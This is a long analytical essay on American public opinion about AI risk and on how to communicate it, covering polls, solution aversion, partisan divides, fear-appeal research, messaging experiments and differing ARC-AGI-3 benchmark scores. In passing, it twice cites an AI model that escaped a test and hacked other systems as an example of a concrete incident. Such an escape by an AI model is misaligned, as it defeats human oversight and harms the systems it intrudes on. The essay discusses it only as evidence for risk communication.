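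Quinnipiac found that this support was very high in 2026, even though confidence in government had fallen. If trust in government caused the support, support should have fallen too. Rising fear of AI may have made up for the loss of trust, or people may want a rule carried out by an institution they distrust less than the current administration. Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a good reason to want someone outside those companies to check their work.

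Believing that AI is inevitable can make people less confident that anything can be done about it, even if they trust the government. Thinking that nobody could succeed is different from thinking that the current officials will fail, but pollsters rarely distinguish the two. The 77% who told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down or stop presumably don't all think the pace is beyond human control, but some might, because people can want something they consider impossible.

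The belief that AI progress is inevitable can be a reasonable conclusion or an excuse. Rogers counted fatalism among the ways people relieve fear without addressing the danger, and "it's coming whatever we do" is comfortable to believe if the alternative is a long political fight. But people may also believe it because several companies in several countries are building similar systems, so stopping one would achieve little. Governments have held back some technologies, including human cloning and, in some countries, nuclear power. Neither offered the same commercial and military rewards as AI, so these examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely for AI.

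People's expectations of China matter for the same reason. Suppose two voters both think AI poses a 20% risk of disaster, and that a slowdown would halve the risk if China joined but wouldn't reduce it otherwise. One thinks there is a 10% chance that China would join, and so expects a slowdown to reduce the risk by one percentage point on average (0.1 × 10). The other thinks the chance is 60% and expects a reduction of six points. A pollster who asked only about the threat would record the same answer from both.

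President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because China could gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders reported. Americans seem receptive to that premise. In a Pew survey, 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats said they distrust China to regulate AI properly, according to IP CloseUp's *GOP and Dem Voters are Equally Concerned About A.I* (2026). But this doesn't mean they expect China to reject an agreement, since China might regulate AI badly and still agree to a limit that served its own interests. Expecting a race may also make people want more AI, as Jungherr and colleagues suggested about military AI.

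People also need to know whether others would join them. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) found that 69% of nearly 130,000 people surveyed in 125 countries were willing to give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but on average people thought only 43% of their compatriots would. People who underestimate support this badly may stay quiet because they think a campaign is hopeless, and their silence gives others the same impression.

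Nobody seems to have run an equivalent study on AI regulation. The closest evidence comes from Battiston and colleagues, who asked in their follow-up survey which petitions people expected others to sign. Participants correctly expected the balanced and pessimistic petitions to be far more popular than the optimistic one. Of those who signed on Change.org, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. So people seem to know roughly which way others lean, but they could still underestimate how many others want action. If Americans guessed on average that 60% of the public supported independent safety standards, their error would be as large as the one about climate.

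### Disliking the remedy

Solution aversion means doubting a problem because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, psychologists at Duke University, proposed the idea in *Solution Aversion* (2014) to explain why Republicans in the United States doubted climate change more than Democrats did. They suspected that many Republicans objected mainly to the taxes and regulations usually proposed alongside the warnings.

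In one experiment, participants read a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise this century, together with a remedy. For some, the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, and for others it was a free-market solution, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise by at least the stated amount, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

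Solution aversion isn't limited to conservatives. In another of Campbell and Kay's experiments, people who favoured gun control played down how common violent home break-ins were when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

These experiments resemble the threat test for motivated dismissal, because they kept the evidence the same and changed only something unwelcome. A proposed remedy shouldn't affect how fast the planet warms, but it can affect how much a reader trusts the source. A Republican who suspects that scientists exaggerate warming to justify regulation has an honest reason to trust a warning more when it comes with a free-market remedy, though that reader may still be wrong about the scientists' motives.

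Many of the proposed remedies for the threat from AI could put someone off. An investor may not want a pause, a libertarian may not want a government licence for large models, and a programmer who dislikes unions may not want collective bargaining over automation. Someone on the left may be equally put off by the argument that the United States must build powerful AI first to keep China from getting it. If solution aversion works here as it did for climate change, each of them will tend to find the threat less convincing when it is presented with the remedy they dislike.

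*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), a news article, describes a survey in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect jobs, prices and product quality. People who saw AI as a threat favoured policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists favoured retraining and other help for workers to adapt. People's beliefs about AI's effects were also associated with their politics.

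People may judge the threat first and then choose a policy to match, or they may judge the threat by how they feel about the policy. In the second case, called solution aversion, a person who hates the idea of banning a technology decides that it can't be very dangerous. Borwein and colleagues' survey can't show whether the judgment or the policy preference came first. Finding out would take an experiment like Campbell and Kay's, in which everyone reads the same report about an AI model, but some read that the answer is federal licensing and others that it is private insurance or better security software.

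### The party split

Republicans and Democrats now differ over AI, and solution aversion is one possible reason. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, it went from 45% to 44%.

Other polls also find Democrats more worried, but by very different margins. Pew's September report, *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs*, which Roser cites, found a gap of only seven points in general concern. In May, YouGov (2026) found a larger gap in pessimism about AI's long-term effects. The gap was larger still in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll that asked how serious the risks are. And *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll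 of 1,007 likely voters the same month, asked whether people prioritised safety or innovation:

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, cited by Roser | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| *Trump and AI* | Prioritise safety over innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| YouGov, May | Pessimistic about long-term effects | 59% | 46% | 13 |
| YouGov, September | Risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

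The parties differ most over how serious the risks are and hardly at all over whether safety should come first. That is not what we would expect if Republicans doubted the threat because they disliked the remedy. Few Republicans can oppose independent safety standards either, since only 9% of respondents did in Quinnipiac's poll. Even if all of them were Republicans, they would make up only 30% of Republicans, assuming that 30% of adults are Republicans.

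"Safety" is a vague word, though, and doesn't refer to the government. Republicans might react differently to a federal agency with the power to shut down a model. Ipsos' *Where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI data centers* found that Republicans were more likely to want a smaller government role in data centres, while Democrats were more likely to worry about their environmental impact. That could be solution aversion, but Republicans may care less about this kind of environmental harm. People in both parties were more likely to oppose building data centres than to support it.

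The timing also fits solution aversion poorly. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. A Democratic president would have written any federal rules in those years, so if dislike of Democratic regulation made Republicans discount the threat, they should have been less worried then. By June 2025, the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The Republican figure had fallen by nine points since 2023, while the Democratic figure had risen by 20 points since 2021.

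YouGov's trend is a little easier to reconcile with solution aversion. Conservatives' fear of extinction stayed flat while AI became much more capable, and it might have risen if they hadn't associated the danger with regulation. But almost any explanation can fit a flat trend. For example, many conservatives may have already expected rapid progress when they answered in 2023, in which case later progress gave them no reason to change their answer.

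Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference by political ideology in how people responded to the politician's statements. If solution aversion were at work, people on the right should have resisted the pessimistic statement, which promised to protect workers from AI. However, the experiment tested the threat and the remedy together, and it mainly measured which policies people wanted, not how serious they thought the threat was. It also ended just before the 2024 US election. The politician had no party, so the experiment wouldn't show whether people take their views on AI from their party's leaders.

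Trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend on who holds office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024, under President Biden, to 74% in 2026, under President Trump. Among Republicans, the share fell from 70% to 61%. This reversal suggests that many people were judging the president when asked about the government.

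Opinions of AI itself may have moved for the same reason. In a poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Trump has promoted AI, so people may have come to like it more or less depending on how they feel about him. But this can't explain the whole trend, because concern rose in both parties between 2021 and 2023, when Biden was president and ChatGPT first brought AI into the news.

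Alongside this effect, people could be taking cues from the politicians they support. Trump tells supporters that slowing down would help China, and Democrats are making anxiety about AI a theme for the 2028 presidential election (Mills and Curi, 2026, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*). But that report came out at the end of October, after the polls in the table, so Democratic politicians may be following their voters at least as much as leading them.

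The cues don't seem very strong yet. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% weren't sure about it. Voters also hadn't settled on which party to trust on AI. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports found a significant Democratic advantage.

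In the pandemic, a party split did affect behaviour. Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data and found that US counties that voted for Trump in 2016 distanced 14% less in the spring of 2020 than counties that voted for Hillary Clinton. This could reflect dislike of lockdowns or the influence of party leaders. In Harper and colleagues' British sample, politics didn't predict compliance, although British conservatives had similar reasons to dislike a lockdown. Their own party's government had imposed it, whereas Trump had often played down the virus. The British sample was small, but the contrast is what one would expect if party leaders mattered more than dislike of lockdowns.

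A party gap doesn't show which side is judging AI badly. Liberals may be responding to three years of evidence that conservatives have discounted, or they may worry about AI partly because they dislike the president who promotes it. If Democrats become much less afraid of extinction after the presidency next changes party, even as AI keeps improving, a good part of their fear in 2026 was probably about who was in charge.

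## Whether to warn with fear, hope or concrete harms

A campaigner who wants the public to take AI more seriously can warn that it might end humanity, explain how a new rule would make that less likely, or leave extinction out and talk about harm to jobs and children. Only a few researchers have compared these messages directly, so most of the evidence comes from older campaigns about smoking, vaccines and the climate.

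### The dispute over fear appeals

Health organisations disagree about whether to frighten people. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Researchers also disagree, though less than it seems.

The largest review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), supports using fear. It combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 participants. In each sample, some people saw a frightening message, and the rest saw a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards what the messages recommended by 0.29 standard deviations on average. This means a random person who saw the frightening message would score higher than a random person from the other group about 58% of the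 time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

Witte and Allen had also found a positive effect in 2000. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, fear appeals made threats seem more severe and changed behaviour, at least when people believed they could protect themselves.

In the 2015 review, messages had an effect of 0.43 when they said that the remedy works or that people can manage it, and 0.21 when they said neither. The effect was also 0.43 for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for repeated ones, such as exercising. Messages that stressed only the severity of the harm changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour could have been zero (the 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that stressed both severity and personal risk did change behaviour (0.24 to 0.63). Warnings of extinction usually dwell on severity, which hardly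 anyone disputes, so they may leave out the personal risk that gets people to act.

In 21 samples where researchers compared at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages didn't seem to work better than the moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24).

The review also found larger effects in samples with more women, by about 0.03 for every ten percentage point increase in the share of women. The average sample was 66% female, so a rough calculation puts the effect in an all-male audience at only about 0.09. This pattern comes from comparing studies that may have differed in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that the average effect applies to an audience of male engineers.

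The best-known critics of fear appeals are Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok. Their *Threatening communication* (2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured people's behaviour, not just their intentions. In the six studies that qualified, a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (effect size 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (effect size 0.71). Kok and colleagues went further in 2018. Their central argument, according to Malouff's *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018), was that fear appeals usually fail to change health behaviour. Malouff was one of several researchers who wrote replies disputing it.

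### Why the two sides count different studies

To test whether the effect of a threat depends on efficacy, an experimenter needs four groups, one for each combination of high or low threat and high or low efficacy. Most experiments on fear appeals don't have all four. Peters and colleagues excluded those experiments, which left a clean test but very little data. Tannenbaum and colleagues had a lot of data because they included them, but the designs were mixed. In many of their studies the comparison group saw no message, so part of the 0.29 effect could come from the information in the message rather than the fear.

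An average can also hide the pattern that the critics describe. Suppose a threat has no effect on people who doubt the remedy and an effect of 0.58 on everyone else. If each group is half the audience, the average effect is 0.29, and both sides would have reported their data correctly.

Tannenbaum and colleagues' own data include studies that support each side. In an anti-smoking experiment by Wong and Cappella, the threat had no effect on people's intentions without an efficacy message (−0.01) and a large effect with one (0.81). In a 1966 experiment by Chu in Taiwan, the effect on behaviour was positive even when efficacy was low (0.36), though it was far larger when efficacy was high (1.71).

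Both sides expect a threat to have little effect on people who doubt that they can do anything about it, but they disagree about whether the message backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals did more harm than good on average, although many individual studies had negative results. Messages without an efficacy statement still had a positive average effect of 0.21, which also counts against a general backfire.

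That figure is weaker evidence about AI, though, because smokers already know that quitting helps, even if a warning doesn't mention it, while people have no such obvious remedy for a loss of control over AI. For warnings about that, the critics' six studies may be a better guide than the average of 248 samples, though six is a small number.

An earlier review, *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (2014), supports the critics on what a message should contain. It summarised six meta-analyses and concluded that information about coping, especially information that raises self-efficacy, promotes protective action more than information about the threat does. This fits the evidence that efficacy predicts behaviour better than perceived threat does.

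### From feeling to behaviour

Campaigners usually want people to act, and there is less evidence that fear appeals change what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and vaccine uptake was the same in both groups.

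One explanation is that people can be frightened without knowing what to do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* describes the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory that emotions mostly help people learn from what they have just done. A driver who takes a bend too fast gets a fright, thinks about why, and learns not to overtake there. A driver frightened by a film hasn't made a mistake, so may have nothing to learn from the fear. An article about rogue AI is even further from anything its readers have done.

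A frightening message can also have side effects that the campaigner isn't measuring. *Misinformation lingers in memory* reports that when Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed parents images of sick children to encourage vaccination, the images increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Perhaps thinking about sick children made it easier for parents to believe in other dangers to children. A frightening message about AI could similarly make people believe less well-supported claims about AI, but nobody seems to have checked.

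### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate campaigners have faced a similar choice. In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 Berkeley students one of two versions of a news article about global warming. Both began with the same facts, but one ended with catastrophic consequences and the other with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just and people generally get what they deserve became more sceptical about global warming after reading the bleak version, and less sceptical after reading the hopeful one.

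Feinberg and Willer's explanation is that a disaster that kills innocent people contradicts the belief in a just world, and some readers find it easier to doubt the disaster than to give up that belief. Human extinction would contradict the belief at least as strongly. But both experiments were small, the second with only 45 participants, so they are weak evidence that gloomy messages generally cause disbelief.

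A much larger trial gives a better idea of the average effect. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task that got real trees planted.

The gloomy message, meant to arouse negative emotions, increased sharing by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. Making climate change feel closer to home raised belief the most, by 2.3%, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. No intervention got people to earn more trees, and several, including the gloomy message, led them to earn fewer.

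Sharing a post takes seconds and earning a tree took real work, so it isn't surprising that a short message affected only the sharing. Someone who judged the gloomy message by its shares would have thought it a great success. Campaigners who judge AI warnings by views and reposts could make the same mistake.

### Threats and appeals to others in the pandemic

In mid-March 2020, Jillian Jordan, Erez Yoeli and David Rand compared two messages asking Americans to take precautions against the coronavirus. One asked people to avoid catching it, and the other asked them to avoid spreading it. The appeal to protect others did more to raise people's intentions to take precautions. When the researchers repeated the comparison in the second half of April, the two messages were about equally effective.

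The virus was no less contagious after those six weeks, but people had heard much more about it. A message that works well when a danger is new may lose its advantage once the danger is widely known. AI is changing quickly, so a test of AI messages from 2024 or 2025 may already be out of date.

*How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites an earlier meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of following health advice persuaded people more than messages about the costs of ignoring it. Charles Dorison and colleagues then tested two versions of the same advice on 15,929 people in 84 countries during the pandemic. Some read that they could endanger themselves and others by not taking precautions, and others read that they could protect themselves and others by taking them. The threatening version made people more anxious but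 had little or no effect on their intentions or their views on policy.

Both versions gave the same information, and most readers already knew the virus was dangerous. The experiment therefore shows that alarming wording adds little to a familiar warning, not that people ignore a danger that is new to them.

### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger ran one of the few experiments comparing emotional appeals about AI. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused or lost control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

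The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Readers rated existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article increased the share who chose 7 from 2% to 9% and cut the share who chose 1 to a third of its level in the control group.

All three articles made people more supportive of a federal agency to regulate AI, like the one that approves drugs. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could have been due to chance. The survey's other policy, a six-month pause on some AI development, had the most support among readers of the fearful article.

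Roniger's analysis suggests why. Readers who felt more fear supported regulation more, which should have favoured the fearful article. But readers found the hopeful article more credible and were more confident after reading it that regulation would work, which seems to have made up for the weaker fear. A pause, however, makes more sense to someone who thinks the danger is close and efforts to reduce it are going badly, and the hopeful article would have weakened both beliefs.

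These explanations are tentative. Roniger didn't randomly assign how credible people found an article, so people who already favoured regulation may have been readier to believe it. Roniger also wrote all three articles, only one of each kind, so some other difference between them could have produced the results. Roniger admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely.

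The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months. Roniger didn't check whether they did.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics object to warnings of extinction because they think these distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines about either existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

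The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would support the critics, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 points, so a small distraction effect remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

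The experiments can't show what happens to newspapers, regulators and research funders. Their time and money are more limited than a survey respondent's concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on extinction risk can't spend that month on biased hiring software, even if voters still worry about both.

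Hoes and Gilardi also found that people rated present harms as much more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact about equally. The University of Zurich's news story, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, reports this as greater worry about the present, though the difference was mainly about probability. Oddly, extinction did not score much higher on impact, perhaps because people who had given misinformation an 8 had little room left on a ten-point scale.

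Describing a catastrophe more vividly is unlikely to persuade people who doubt it will happen. They need a reason to think it more likely, and Engagious's participants seem to have found one in the account of a real incident.

### Jobs and children against extinction

The experiment with the least favorable results for extinction warnings was run by people who are themselves worried about extinction. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

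Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it was fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should begin with harms people can relate to and use the resulting pressure to win rules, such as safety testing and independent audits, that would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

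The method forces people to choose, which is an advantage over rating scales, where people can call everything important, but it measures only relative preference. Suppose 10% of readers would sign a petition after seeing the jobs message, 8% after seeing the extinction message, and 3% after seeing no message. The extinction message would lose every comparison with the jobs message, yet still more than double the number of signatures. Without a control group, Trippenbach and colleagues can't distinguish a message that works slightly less well from one that doesn't work at all.

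The participants also didn't sign anything, and this matters because in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, far more people said they would sign a petition than did. People may also be poor judges of what would move them. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs, in particular. Participants cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the risk with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore lead people to retrain instead of getting involved in politics.

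Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. The other two averaged zero, meaning that people picked them as best and worst about equally often. Better-written messages about extinction might have done better too.

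The researchers are not neutral, since they work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and wrote the paper to work out how to mobilise the public. Their ranking could still be right. Extinction is among the risks they most want to prevent, so they would presumably have been glad to find that talking about it works. That makes the result a little more credible than one that suited them. But they had argued against extinction messages before they described the test, and they chose the wording of all 18 messages.

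Later polls weaken part of the case made by Trippenbach and colleagues, who wrote that three years of prominent warnings had produced no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. By September 2026, most Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, and YouGov found a large rise in concern among liberals. Yet AI still ranked low among voters' priorities, so Trippenbach and colleagues may have been right that worry about extinction doesn't easily turn into political pressure.

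The contrast between concrete harms and extinction may also be less sharp than it was in 2025. An AI model escaping a test and hacking other systems is a concrete event that bears directly on whether people could lose control of AI. A new experiment should include a message about such an incident, a control group and a real petition.

### Terror management theory

Trippenbach and colleagues partly explain the failure of extinction messages with terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and that they respond by defending their self-esteem and existing worldview. If so, a warning that everyone will die would lead people to dismiss it. The researchers call their use of the theory "inferential" and acknowledge that nobody has tested it directly on messages about AI.

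Researchers have had trouble replicating the theory's findings. In 2022, the Many Labs 4 project reported that 17 laboratories had tried to repeat a well-known 1994 experiment, in which thinking about death made Americans prefer someone who praised their country to someone who criticised it. The laboratories found no such effect among about 1,550 participants, whether or not the original researchers had advised them. Defenders of the theory replied that many of the groups were too small. Even so, the result is a reason for campaigners not to rely heavily on the effect.

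The theory's record with fear appeals is mixed. It predicts that mentioning death should weaken a message that asks people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as tanning. The average effect was −0.11 in 18 samples that mentioned death and 0.48 in six that didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that mentioning death doesn't weaken such messages, because the intervals for the two groups overlapped, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. Calculated from the published intervals, the difference is 0.59, with an interval from about 0.03 to 1.15, which just excludes zero. With so few studies, and a regression that the researchers say led to the same conclusion as their intervals, this evidence neither strongly supports the theory nor clearly refutes it.

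Few people base their self-esteem on opposing AI safety standards, so this prediction has little relevance to most AI campaigns. An engineer who is proud of building AI might be an exception.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence also fits the theory poorly. They report that searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news coverage of teenagers who had died, and searches for AI regulation rose at the same time. Those stories are about death, and people wanted to read them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality. The researchers also count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a successful warning, and explain that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

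That explanation depends on familiarity rather than fear of death. It suggests that extinction messages do badly because people find the danger unlikely and hard to picture, which would also explain Hoes and Gilardi's results. If so, campaigners can offer better evidence of the danger instead of avoiding any mention of death.

### How much fear is fair

A message that succeeds in raising concern can still leave people with a less accurate view of the risk. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of some disaster. One reader puts it at 2% and another at 30%, and a frightening article raises both estimates by five percentage points. The first reader's estimate is now closer to 10%, and the second's is further away. An experiment that measures only whether perceived risk went up would count both changes as successes.

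Nobody can say exactly how much fear AI deserves, since experts disagree so widely about the chance of a catastrophe, but communicators can still stay within the evidence they have. If an AI model hacked other systems after escaping a test, it is fair to describe what it did and say that it might do worse, but not to suggest that this happens every week or that a takeover is now certain.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", to take advantage of the availability heuristic. This is good advice for getting attention, but it relies on people's known tendency to overestimate how common something is when examples come easily to mind. A campaigner who tells parents about a child's suicide should also give the best available estimate of how often chatbots contribute to such deaths, or admit that nobody knows.

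Campaigners who use warnings about jobs to win support for rules against catastrophe face a similar problem. They can honestly say that AI threatens jobs if they believe it, but if they don't, or if they hide their main reason for wanting the rules, they are asking people to support the rules on false grounds. People who discover this would have good reason to distrust the next warning.

Exaggeration also seems to achieve little. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, and the threatening pandemic message mainly made people anxious. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953: people stop paying attention, turn against the person giving the warning, or avoid and play down the threat. Turning against that person may be defensive, but it is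 justified if the warning was exaggerated.

### Choosing a message

The best message depends on the communicator's goal. The evidence is strongest for raising awareness and weakest for prompting action, because most of these experiments measured what people thought or intended, not what they did.

| Aim | Message the evidence favours | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness: people notice the issue and talk about it | A true and striking incident, or a frank description of the danger. The gloomy climate message increased sharing the most. | The same climate message reduced effort on the tree-planting task, so shares are a poor measure of success. |
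| Accurate belief: people's estimates match the evidence | What happened, how often, who checked it and what remains uncertain, in a moderate tone. | This rests mostly on reasoning. The experiments measured whether concern rose, not whether it became more accurate. |
| Support for a policy | The danger, followed by an explanation of how the policy would reduce it. Roniger's hopeful article made regulation seem more effective. | The differences in support for regulation were small, and the fearful article did better for a pause. |
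| Action: people sign, vote, retrain or prepare | A risk that applies to the reader, and one specific thing to do once, with evidence that it helps. Fear appeals work better with efficacy statements and one-time requests. | Most of this evidence comes from health. If no useful action exists, more fear is unlikely to help. |

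## How to check your own judgement of a capability report

Someone reading about a new AI model can dismiss too much or take fright too easily, and neither mistake feels like one at the time. The auditors who discounted AI-based advice after writing about their weak skills presumably thought they were judging it on its merits. Trying to be fair is therefore probably not enough, and a fixed procedure may help:

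| Step | In practice | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim exactly | Name the system, the task, the conditions and the comparison. | Apparently not, but it takes a minute. |
| Grade the method | Decide how good the study is before considering what it implies. | Apparently not on readers of AI news. |
| Swap the result | Ask whether the same study with the opposite result would have convinced you. | Yes, in experiments since 1984. |
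| Separate truth from remedy | Settle how likely the claim is before asking whether anything can be done. | No. Experiments on solution aversion show the problem, not that this step cures it. |
| Commit in advance | Write down what would change your mind, and by how much. | Not on its own. Scientists do something similar when they register predictions. |
| Update | Change your estimate by as much as the evidence justifies. | Yes, as part of forecasting training. |
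| Score yourself | Compare your old estimates with what happened. | Only alongside other methods. |

### What the experiments found

The idea of swapping the result comes from a 1984 study by the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston. They gave students with strong views on the death penalty two pieces of research, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students tended to rate the research they agreed with as better. Telling some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible helped little. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated the research the same way if it had found the opposite, and this reduced the bias more. An experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality gave a similar result.

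Thinking of reasons against a number also weakens its influence. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just heard. Even experts' estimates drifted, but less if they first listed arguments against the number. A headline score of 100% could also be an anchor. Two or three arguments are probably enough. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that asking people for ten ways an event could have turned out differently made the real outcome seem more inevitable, apparently because ten were hard to think of.

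In a 2019 trial, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge gave graduate students one training session on confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what you already believe. Either before or after the session, the students also worked on a business case, without knowing that it tested the training. Those who had trained first were less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed their initial hypothesis. The training seems to work even when nobody reminds people to use it.

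Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested forecasting training in a tournament on world politics that began in 2011 with funding from US intelligence. They gave a randomly chosen group of volunteers less than an hour of training, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Over four years, the trained forecasters' error scores were 6–11% lower than those of the untrained. Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions were also more accurate, but the study didn't randomly assign people to do this, and they may have done better because they followed the news more closely.

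It is unclear how well this carries over to AI. Superforecasters, who got their name from that tournament, later underestimated AI progress. Starting from past rates helps less when the rate is changing.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and reach the goal without wasting moves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

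TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives two scores for the model: 100% on an adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did better (81.2%).

The standard and adapted setups differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model on the standard setup carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies on equal terms. The adapted score is probably more relevant to a worker wondering what their employer could buy, because OpenAI's customers can use those features.

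Neither score measures artificial general intelligence (AGI) or effects on jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared "the AGI era" in September, when the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the adapted setup. That model scored 62.7% on the standard setup.

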